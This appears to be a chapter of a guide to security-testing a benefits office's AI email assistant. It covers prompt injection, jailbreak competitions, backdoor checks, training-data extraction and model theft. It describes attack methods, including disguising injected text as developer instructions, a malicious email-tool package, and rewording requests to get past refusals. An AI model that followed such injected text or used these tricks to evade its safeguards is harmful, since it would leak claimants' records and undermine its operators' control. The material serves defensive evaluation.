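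An attacker who takes over the download page could replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature protects against this, because the developer creates it with a secret key and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The reviewers should get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, or the attacker could replace that too. Neither a hash nor a signature detects poisoning that happened during training, since the developer would publish a valid hash and signature for the backdoored model.

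Model files can also carry ordinary malware. Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide code in a model file or its accompanying data that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Python's pickle format, long commonly used to store models, allows this by design. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, whose files connected to an outside computer when loaded. The site's scanner had not marked them as unsafe. ReversingLabs thought they were probably tests of a technique, not a live attack. Formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and a description of them, so the office can require one of these formats. It should also check whether the model comes with separate program files, and load it for the first time on an isolated machine.

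### Inventories and tool servers

ETSI requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them. For the assistant, the inventory would list the base model, any adapter, the training data sets, the software packages, the hidden instructions and every connected tool, with each item's supplier, version and, if it has one, hash. When researchers report a flaw in a package, the office can check the inventory to see whether it uses the affected version, instead of having to ask the contractor, who may not know.

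Under ETSI's provisions, an operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component must give a written reason, such as the lack of another supplier. It must also assess the risk, add safeguards and share the reason with users in a form they can understand. Developers and operators must rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the office can't just copy the scores from the supplier's website.

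Tool servers are programs that give a language model functions such as "search the calendar" or "send an email", often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. They deserve particular attention because anyone can publish one, and it usually runs with the passwords or access tokens of the account it serves.

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package that posed as the connector for the email service Postmark. After a series of harmless versions, its publisher had added a line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. The benefits office might well have chosen such a package to send its replies. A test that only checked whether the email arrived would have passed, while a complete record of outgoing messages would have shown the extra recipient. But reviewers who examined one of the harmless versions would have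 found nothing.

The office should keep each tool server at a fixed version and turn off automatic updates, so that someone can check new code before it is installed. The reviewers also need to confirm the publisher's identity, since a package's name doesn't prove who published it. A tool server also gives the model a written description of each function. A hostile publisher can put a prompt injection there, so someone has to read the descriptions as well as the code.

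### Closed models bought as a service

Most of these checks require the office or its contractor to have the files. With a closed model, the assistant sends text to the supplier's servers, and the weights stay there. The office can't run Microsoft's scanner on the model or compare its hash with a published one. It can still inspect the connecting software and the tool servers, but for the model itself it depends largely on what the supplier provides.

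| What the office cannot check | Evidence it can ask for | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the weights contain a backdoor | Results of the supplier's scans, or a report by an independent assessor who had access to the weights | That the scans would have caught it |
| Where the training data came from | A description of the sources, collection dates and filtering | That the description is complete |
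| Which model answers its requests | A named, fixed version and a promise of notice before changes | That the servers run that version |
| Who can alter the weights or the supplier's hidden instructions | A description of access controls and a log of changes | That insiders cannot get around the controls or the log |

ETSI's standard gives the office only limited support in asking for this. Under the standard, developers must document their systems, but they only "should" make the documentation available to operators and share the results of security tests. They "can" also show operators the log of changes to hidden instructions. If the office wants any of this evidence, it should write the request into the contract, including notice of model updates. A city office may have little bargaining power with a large AI company, so it may have to rely on published documents or choose a supplier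 that offers more.

Reviewers can also search for backdoors using only the model's answers, but the results so far are modest. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models without looking at their weights. Repeating the same prompt set off a backdoor in 1 of 120 combinations of prompt and model. Feeding each answer back in as the next prompt did so in 23 of 120, although neither method set off a backdoor in one of the six models. The models were open, and the researchers could recognise their backdoors. A reviewer might set off an unknown backdoor in a commercial service without realising it.

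A closed model may be no riskier than an open one. An established supplier with good records and a contract may deserve more trust than an anonymous person who uploads an open model, and access to the weights is of little use to an office with nobody to examine them. With either kind of model, removing permissions the assistant doesn't need limits what a hidden backdoor could do.

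## Testing whether inputs can manipulate the system

After mapping the attack paths and checking the suppliers' parts, the reviewers attack the assistant. They turn each path into one or more scenarios. Setting up a fair test and establishing what the assistant did often take longer than writing the malicious email.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose the reviewers first test whether a stranger's email can make the assistant disclose another claimant's record. They need both an ordinary task and a malicious one. AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework from ETH Zurich that CAISI used in its experiments, pairs the two in every scenario. While working on the ordinary task, an agent comes across data containing an attack that tries to divert it to the malicious one. Here the ordinary task is to say when a payment will arrive, and the malicious one is to reveal someone else's file.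 The reviewers invent the other claimant and give him a case number and address that appear nowhere else, so if either turns up in an outgoing message, it must have come from his file.

Testers first run the scenario without an attack. If the assistant can't open the attachment, for example, an attack hidden in it will fail for a reason that has nothing to do with security.

Next, they put the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could put it, such as the body of an email or a scanned letter. Putting it in the assistant's hidden instructions would be cheating, since no claimant can edit those. Automated attackers are prone to this. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI attacker trained at OpenAI. Its developers let it change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and used automatic checks to reject attacks that broke the rules.

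The reviewers then let the assistant process the email with all its tools connected, and judge it by its actions as well as its reply. The assistant may send the stranger a polite refusal and also send the record to another address. It may also say that the file is on its way when the log contains no such message, or give a case number it made up. The reviewers therefore search every outgoing message and web request for the planted details, and check which records the assistant opened.

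A simple program can do that search. For vaguer goals, such as getting the assistant to give misleading payment advice, testers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study of 12 defences mentioned earlier, that an attack may fool the judge as well as the target. They checked all their successful attacks by hand. A small office could do the same, since it will probably have only dozens to check.

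For each run, the reviewers record the exact text, where they placed it, the versions of the model and connecting software, the settings, the full log of actions and the verdict. Before repeating the test unchanged, they restore the mailbox and the case files so that text left over from one run can't affect the next. The results will vary; when the organisers of one large competition reran successful attacks against the same model, some failed. The number of repeats depends on how precisely the office needs to know the success rate.

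The reviewers also have to send plenty of ordinary emails, because an assistant that refused every request would pass all the attack tests but be useless. Wallace and colleagues dealt with the same problem in training by rewarding the models under attack for finishing their original task as well as for resisting.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let models reach real organisations' systems. The benefits office should therefore test a copy of the assistant, with invented records, separate passwords and a mail server that delivers nothing to the outside world. Before the first simulated attack, someone who did not build the test environment should try to reach the internet and the live database from inside it. CAISI used a similar arrangement to test whether an attacker could make an agent download and run a malicious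 program, with a Docker container (an isolated software environment) serving as the user's computer.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, so some testers eventually move to the live system. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI let its AI attacker practise in simulation and then used it to attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. The attacker cut an item's price to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. This confirmed that attacks developed in simulation can work on a real system. A benefits office can't run the same experiment on its live system because it could disrupt payments that claimants need for rent.

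### Evasion tests for predictive models

Suppose the office also uses a predictive model to sort scanned forms. To test it for evasion attacks, the reviewers take scans that it sorts correctly, alter them in ways a claimant could, and count how many it then missorts. A person should still be able to read each altered form; otherwise, the test only shows that the model can't sort illegible forms. The reviewers try cropping and blurring first, because real attackers use them.

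The reviewers can then try optimised changes. If they have the model's weights, they can use projected gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's error. It then shifts the whole image slightly in the direction that most increases the error, and repeats this many times while keeping the total change below a set limit. Without the weights, reviewers have to work from the model's scores, or from the chosen category alone, which usually takes more queries. They should record which kind of access they had, because a model that resists an attacker who sees only the category may fail against one who has a copy of the model.

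Nasr and colleagues recall that programs of this kind use little computing power and broke defences for image models far more effectively than any person could. Text is harder to attack this way, because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount, and a small change of wording may have large and unpredictable effects. GCG, a well-known method, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a string of 20 tokens. Experts working by trial and error routinely do better than such programs, so testers of language models mostly work with ordinary wording.

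### Prompt injection and persuasion

The reviewers test two ways of manipulating the language model, indirect prompt injection and open attempts to persuade it to break its rules. An attacker can easily combine the two at the benefits office, since the person who sends the attachment also writes the covering email.

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, ran a public competition that covered both direct and indirect attacks. In one example, which resembles the benefits office's problem, a user persuades a medical assistant over several messages to look up and disclose another patient's records. Across the competition, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For actions that the agent's rules prohibited, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

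Newer models show a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by the company's automated attacker and 3.77% of attacks in its indirect tests. The attacks and their goals differed between these tests, so how the attack arrived may not explain the whole gap. It still makes sense for the office to spend more of its testing time on attachments and stored letters than on open requests.

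Successful attacks often make an outsider's text look like something more trustworthy, such as new instructions from the developer or reasoning that the model has already done. Zou and colleagues also describe attacks made to look like the start of a new session under different rules. Nasr and colleagues found an attack that presents the harmful action as a step the agent must complete before it can do the user's task. Such a text can read like ordinary office procedure, as the EchoLeak email did. The reviewers should therefore write some attacks in the language of benefits administration, with plausible form names and deadlines.

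Persuasion tests need to cover the office's own rules as well as the developer's. The developer probably trained the model to refuse help with weapons or malicious software. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared four leading models on rules of this kind in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The estimated cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking each model differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

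Those results may help the office choose a model, but they don't show whether someone posing as a claimant's daughter could get his new address by asking politely over five emails. The developer probably didn't train the model on the office's rules about relatives, landlords and caseworkers from other cities, so the reviewers have to write such conversations themselves. They have to continue each one for several messages, because a model that refuses the first request may comply with a later one.

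### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

The simplest way to test an assistant is to run a published list of attacks against it. In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, showed how misleading the result can be when it tested agents that used Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI then worked with red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They used a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workplace to develop the attacks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments, so a real attacker might succeed without knowing much about the system around the model.

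A reviewer who had used only the published attacks would have underestimated this model's weakness by a factor of seven, though nobody should expect an 81% success rate against a current model. Repeated attempts raised the success rate further, as described earlier. CAISI's average over five malicious tasks also hid large differences between them. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Reviewers should report results for each harmful goal separately, because an average may hide a rare but disastrous success among easy, trivial ones.

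A fixed list can also contain mistakes. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, partly by fixing bugs in its standard scenarios. As models improve, a fixed list also becomes less useful for telling them apart. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement of its automated attacker, reports that the company's latest models already score about as high as the commonly used tests can measure.

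Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of defences. They attacked each defence with methods adapted to it. The defences included extra instructions that remind the model of its real task, further training on known attacks, filters that look for suspicious text, and hidden checks that an attacker is not supposed to know about. The gaps between fixed and adaptive tests were wide:

| Type of defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
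|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (two defences) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |

Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. One of the hidden checks, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions. The attack program got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% with that information. The program found text that affected the model differently in each run.

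The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when the defence was a filter, its confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, regardless of the resources required. Their percentages therefore don't predict how often an angry claimant would succeed. They also tested the defences one at a time on different benchmarks, and warn against ranking them by these numbers. A supplier's claim to block 99% of attacks means little unless somebody tried to get around that particular product. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defences work, so the contractor should brief the office's reviewers on every filter it installed.

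### What public competitions found

A red-teaming competition lets reviewers test a system against hundreds of people with different ideas for attacking it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends these competitions because human attackers keep adapting, and models may already resist the attacks on published lists.

Zou and colleagues ran a competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025 to attack AI agents built on 22 models. The AI security company Gray Swan hosted it, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every category of behaviour tested.

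That is about 3.4% of attempts, but Zou and colleagues give an overall success rate of 12.7% because they divide successes by user sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in a session. Anyone who compares two studies has to check what each one divides by.

The researchers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario, and most broke them in close to 100% when tested with ten. An attacker who has a collection of attacks that worked elsewhere may not need to invent new ones. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist much better.

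#### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, took place in late 2025, and its results came out in March 2026. 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

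An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its visible reply met further conditions, such as giving the user no sign that anything was wrong. Most people read only an agent's final answer, so a concealed attack can go unnoticed for a long time.

This requirement also lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply. Opus 4.5 acted harmfully in roughly 2% of attempts, and about a quarter of those met the conditions. For the benefits office, a leaked case file is still a leak even if the reply reveals it, so its reviewers should count every harmful action as a successful attack and record separately whether a clerk would have noticed.

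Other features of the competition also pushed the rates up. Participants could see the full conversation and knew which action to trigger, whereas a stranger writing to the office would have to guess much of this. The organisers therefore describe their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance. They also asked suppliers to switch off any extra filters, so the results are for models without that protection. However, the competition left out attacks that unfold over several steps, such as a letter sent in March that takes effect in June. The office can use the rates to compare models, but not to forecast results for its own inbox.

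The organisers also tested whether attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. Of the attacks they selected, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. If reviewers can obtain known attacks, the best ones to start with are therefore those that worked on a robust model.

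#### Newer models

Later tests show rapid progress by some developers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results that Anthropic published for an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan:

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

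In a separate test of browser agents, Anthropic reported no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic was testing its own product against its competitors', so an independent repeat would be useful.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking. In results quoted by Schneier, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, and the attack success rate within 15 attempts was higher for Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%). In OpenAI's own indirect tests, reported by TechRepublic, Luna did best at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that they reported prompt injection results on different tests, which makes quick comparisons unreliable. An office choosing between two models should run both through the same scenarios in its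 own system.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest for AI agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In another public challenge, about 6,000 attempts to hack an AI assistant all failed. Willison (2026) agreed that training had made such attacks much harder. But he would not recommend deploying a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

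### Test sets, automated attackers and people

Until recently, people were clearly better than programs at finding new attacks. On a selection of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 69% of the time, while their human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it counts a success by any one of more than 500 people.

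OpenAI's GPT-Red has since overtaken human attackers in at least one test. It is a language model that attacks other models and learns from the results. It writes an attack to a file, submits it to the target, sees what the target does, then revises the file and tries again. During training, the target models also learned, so GPT-Red had to keep finding new methods. OpenAI ran it on a copy of the Arena's scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

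Some of that advantage comes from practice against the target. Wallace and colleagues found that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the humans when it could write only one attack, and did better when it could query the target first. They also found that, given the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its text after each response beat one that made independent attempts. GPT-Red sometimes also receives the probabilities that the target assigns to each token, which a stranger sending emails would not have.

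The benefits office can't use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it internal. It also couldn't build its own, since training GPT-Red took about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind. The office can get part of the benefit by putting an ordinary language model in a similar loop, if the model's supplier permits this.

An automated attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks that are all versions of one trick. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks became easier to hijack, and that a large set of successes may be the same attack repeated. Human attackers also repeat themselves. In the Arena, one participant submitted all 63 entries in the largest group of near-identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios. Reviewers should group successful attacks by method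 before counting them. Fifty rewordings of a fake developer instruction amount to one finding, and a filter that blocks all fifty may not block any other kind of attack.

The methods differ in cost as much as in results. Once the office has set up a fixed test set, rerunning it costs little more than the model's answers. An automated attacker needs many more queries, and somebody has to check that its successes are genuine. Skilled human testers are usually the most expensive. Zou and colleagues' prize pool of $171,800 came to less than $3 per successful attack, but that figure leaves out the participants' unpaid time and the cost of running the contest. A city office could not attract 2,000 volunteers and would more likely pay a few specialists by the day.

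| Method | Best use | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Checking quickly whether a change has reopened a known weakness | New attacks and weaknesses peculiar to this system |
| Automated attacker | Trying many variations on every attack path | Methods unlike those it already favours, and harm that its judge fails to recognise |
| Human red team | Finding new methods and exploiting knowledge of the office's work | Failures that appear only after thousands of repeats, and scenarios that nobody finds interesting |

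With a limited budget, the office could first run a fixed set of published attacks and repair whatever fails, to avoid paying specialists to find known problems. An automated attacker could then work through all the paths for a few days. The specialists would spend their time on the paths that end in irreversible harm, starting with the disclosure of a case file. They should have the system's design, the list of filters and the logs of earlier attacks, including those that nearly worked. If the specialists find nothing, the reviewers should report how long they tried and what they knew, because an hour of failed attempts is much weaker evidence of security than two weeks of them.

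## Testing for data leaks, model theft and overload

The assistant at the benefits office could leak a case record even without an attack, for instance by opening the file of a claimant with a similar name. The reviewers test retrieval first, because the assistant can look up case records. Its language model was not trained on those records, so nobody can extract them from the model. If the contractor fine-tuned the model on old letters, the reviewers also need to test for leaks of training data, because the letters contain claimants' details too. Model theft is a smaller worry for this office than overload, which could affect every claimant.

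### Records retrieved for the wrong person

The assistant answers a question about a payment by searching the case database, and the results become part of the text that the model reads. A leak starts when the search returns a file that the person asking has no right to see. This can happen if the assistant's account can open every file, or if a search index holds copies of documents without their access rules.

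To test for this, the reviewers again plant unique details in invented files, this time for two claimants with the same surname and similar case numbers. Writing as the first claimant, they ask ordinary questions, sometimes with a mistyped case number, and check whether the second claimant's details appear in the search results or an outgoing message. If the wrong file reached the model but its details didn't appear in the reply, the test has still found a fault, because the next reply may include them. The reviewers should also restrict access to a file and repeat the test, because the search index may still return an old copy.

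Information can also leak from one conversation to another. For example, if the connecting software saves answers to common questions to reduce costs, and stores them by question alone, the next person who asks when a payment will arrive may get someone else's date and amount. To test for this, the reviewers include a made-up word in one claimant's email and try to retrieve it from another address. They send the two emails one after the other, then both at once, because some mix-ups occur only when the system handles several messages together. If the assistant has a long-term memory, they also delete the word, restart the system and ask again.

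### Why hidden instructions should not hold secrets

The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC classifies the disclosure of hidden instructions as a confidentiality attack. Because the model processes its instructions together with the incoming email, any part of those instructions may appear in a reply. Telling the model to keep them secret doesn't reliably prevent this, since it may not follow that instruction either.

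Reviewers can put a harmless marker phrase in the assistant's instructions and ask it to quote, summarise or translate them. They need to compare any answer with the real text, because a model may invent plausible instructions, and a paraphrase can reveal the real ones without including the marker.

The harm from a disclosure depends on what the instructions contain. Leaking a rule about polite greetings is harmless, but leaking a database password would be disastrous. The password does not need to be there, because the connecting software can log in without showing it to the model. Business rules are easier to overlook. If the instructions say that claims above €2,000 get an extra check, a dishonest claimant can ask for €1,990. The reviewers should read the instructions as if a claimant already had a copy, and have the contractor move out of them anything that would cause harm.

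### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It matters most for models like the fraud scorer mentioned earlier. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so the simplest attack flags every record on which the model's error is low.

The average accuracy of a membership inference attack can be misleading. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary attacks that each classify 10,000 people as in or out of the training data. Attack A identifies 10 people with certainty and guesses about the rest, so it is right about 5,005 times. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person, which also comes to 5,005. Attack B is practically useless, but attack A has exposed ten people. The paper also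 reports a real test in which a simple attack classified 60% of images correctly overall, but only 48% of those it was most confident had been in the training data.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. Suppose reviewers test 1,000 records of each kind and allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or one false alarm. If the attack flags 100 training records, its true-positive rate is 10%. That is a serious leak, although the attack's overall accuracy is only about 55%.

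The same attack will work less well on a whole city. Among 100,000 residents, of whom 1,000 were in the data, it would correctly flag 100 people and wrongly flag 99, and the attacker could not tell which were which.

#### Recent results for predictive models

The strongest common attack, LiRA, trains many imitation models, some with the record in question and some without. It then checks which group the real model resembles more in its confidence about that record. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, ran it with 256 imitation models against image classifiers trained in three ways:

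| Training method | Training images found at 0.1% false positives | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA study | 10.3% | 93.6% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 2.7% | 94.1% |
| The same measures, starting from a pretrained model | 0.5% | 97.0% |

Overfitting means learning the training examples too closely, at the expense of general patterns. Reducing it made the models more private and no less accurate, so the office has little reason to accept an overfitted fraud model.

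These rates still overstate the attacker's accuracy, because the researchers set the threshold using the target model's training records. When they set it using the imitation models instead, and only 1% of candidates were in the training data, an average of about a third of the flags on the second type of model were wrong. The records flagged at very strict thresholds also changed a lot between runs, so one run isn't enough to identify which claimants are safe.

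An office that can't afford to train 256 imitation models can ask the contractor for the fraud model's average error on training data and on new data. In these experiments, LiRA worked better when the error on new data was many times the error on training data. That ratio was 71 for the first model in the table and below 2 for the other two.

#### Recent results for language models

Membership inference has been less successful against large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA at this scale (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random outside record. Under typical training conditions, AUC stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for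 guessing. When one model was trained for ten passes over the same data, AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.80. Fine-tuning often repeats a small data set several times, so the contractor should report how many passes it made.

Attacks that train no imitation models need less computing but may find nothing. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks of this kind on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly better than chance. Earlier successes often came from faulty test sets. One test set used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training records and articles from after the start of 2023 as outside records. A simple word-counting program could tell most of them apart without using the language model, because the topics and wording had changed. *CheckMIABench* avoided this problem by comparing text a model had been trained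 on by a certain point with text from the same shuffled collection that it had not yet been trained on. When a supplier provides a membership test, reviewers should ask how the supplier chose the outside records and whether a program without access to the model could have done as well.

### Training-data extraction

Training-data extraction is an attempt to make a model reproduce text it learned from. Membership tests, which estimate whether a text was in the training data, are a poor substitute for attempting extraction. In a study by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the membership test LiRA flagged most confidently had been in the training data. Yet an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one.

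In 2023, researchers obtained training text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever. Later safeguards have made extraction harder, but it is still possible. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers tried random misspellings and rearrangements of the request until one worked. They counted a passage as extracted only if it was at least 100 words long and nearly identical to the book's text.

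Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models. Developers have since released newer models. A famous book is also easy to extract because many copies circulate online and models may see its text repeatedly.

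Repetition can make private details in fine-tuning data extractable too. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. Their attacker knew the text just before each missing detail. From two models, the attacker extracted at least half of the details that appeared 10 times, and from a third model, at least half of those that appeared 50 times. The attacker never extracted half from the fourth model, whose developers had used differential privacy in its original training.

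Differentially private training limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned with it, they extracted nothing from any of the four models, even after 50 repetitions, though the loss in performance varied. Limiting each example's influence without adding noise was less reliable. The planted examples had trained the models to fill in this kind of gap, so ordinary letters might leak less easily.

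If the contractor used old letters, the people most at risk may be advisers who write for many claimants, because an adviser's phone number could appear in fifty signatures, while a claimant's might appear twice. The reviewers should count such repetitions, give the model the beginnings of real training letters, and sample several continuations of each. They should repeat this with letters that were not in the data, to see how often the model guesses a detail correctly by chance. According to a draft outline of security controls from NIST (2026), extraction works better the more the attacker already knows, so the tests should include someone who has seen part of a letter. If private details come out, the contractor would have to remove them from the data and repeat the fine-tuning from the original model, because deleting the old letters doesn't remove what the model has already learned from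 them.

### Copying a model through queries

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses its answers to build a copy. A copy of the office's fraud model would let a dishonest claimant test false claims in private until one passed.

Simple models are easy to copy. Suppose the fraud model multiplies each of 20 facts about a claim by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and returns the exact total. Each query gives an attacker one equation, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to work out the 20 weights and the constant. A limit of 100 queries a day would not delay the attacker.

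Rate limits are more useful when copying a model takes many queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, an attacker would need nearly three years to send 100,000 queries from one account, but only five days from 200 accounts. A limit therefore slows copying but does not prevent it, and somebody may notice the unusual traffic in the meantime. Returning a category instead of an exact score also helps, because each answer reveals less.

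To test the fraud model, the reviewers fix the number of queries, train a copy on the answers and compare the two models on new claims. Overall agreement can be misleading here too, because if the original passes 95% of claims, a copy that passes every claim will agree with it 95% of the time. The reviewers should look separately at the claims the original flags, and check whether false claims that get past the copy also get past the original.

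Testing the email assistant for model theft can wait. An attacker could collect its replies and train a model to imitate them, but it would be easier to pay the supplier for access to the same language model.

### Overload and runaway costs

An attacker can exhaust the assistant's computing capacity or the office's budget. Suppliers usually charge for language models by the token, and an agent may resend the whole task history to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 10-step task uses 110,000 input tokens and a 100-step task uses about 10 million. Ten times as many steps would cost about 92 times as much, unless the supplier charges less for repeated text.

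Overload can happen without an attacker. If the assistant answers an out-of-office message, the other mailbox may send another automatic reply, and the exchange can continue all night. NIST warns of another kind of self-inflicted overload, caused by uncontrolled repetition while an organisation updates a predictive model. It recommends watching for activity outside known limits.

The reviewers test each limit on the isolated copy, with the supplier's permission and a cap on the bill:

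| Limit | Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an attachment | Send a small compressed file that unpacks into thousands of pages | The software rejects it before the model reads it |
| Steps, tokens and time per email | Send a task that never finishes | The supplier's computers stop working on it, and charges stop too |
| Repeated attempts | Make the case database fail every time | The email goes to a clerk after a few attempts |
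| Emails per sender and in total | Flood the inbox from one address, then from many | Other claimants still get answers within the agreed time |
| Daily spending | Exceed a low cap | Staff get a warning before the cap, and no email disappears |

A spending cap protects the budget, but an attacker who uses it up stops the service for everyone. The office therefore also needs smaller limits on each email and each sender, and clerks who can take over when the assistant stops. During the flood tests, the reviewers should keep sending ordinary questions and record the longest waits as well as the average, because the average can look acceptable even if a few claimants wait all day.

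## Checking the safeguards around the model

A manipulated assistant can do only what the surrounding software allows. The reviewers therefore check which safeguards would limit the harm, or alert someone to it, once an attack gets past the language model.

### What each safeguard is for

Training and input filters lower the chance of manipulation. Minimal permissions, isolation from other systems, and access rules written in ordinary code limit what a manipulated model can do. Logs and alerts reveal an attack, ideally early enough for staff to contain it.

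The reviewers should sort every safeguard this way, because a system may have five filters and nothing to limit the damage when they fail. Adaptive attacks have beaten many filters and trained defences, but a persuasive email doesn't change what a database permission allows.

Hard limits can have gaps too, and they take upkeep. In EchoLeak, an approved Microsoft service carried data past a list of approved domains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent's tools to an isolated environment, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

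### Restricting record lookups in code

At the benefits office, the most serious attack path leads from a stranger's email to another claimant's record. Ordinary code can block this path by enforcing the earlier rule that a model gets no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing.

When an email arrives, code outside the model identifies the sender, finds the matching case and opens a session that can read only that case. The model's lookup function accepts no name or case number, so it can only request "the current case". The database enforces the same limit, in case the connecting software has a bug. If the code can't identify the sender, the session has no access to records, and the assistant can only answer general questions or pass the email to a clerk. The code also sets the recipient of the model's reply, so the model can't choose where it goes.

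*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends much the same for a shop's chatbot that can return orders for customers. The shop can ask for the customer's credentials before each action, or block access to other customers' data for the whole session.

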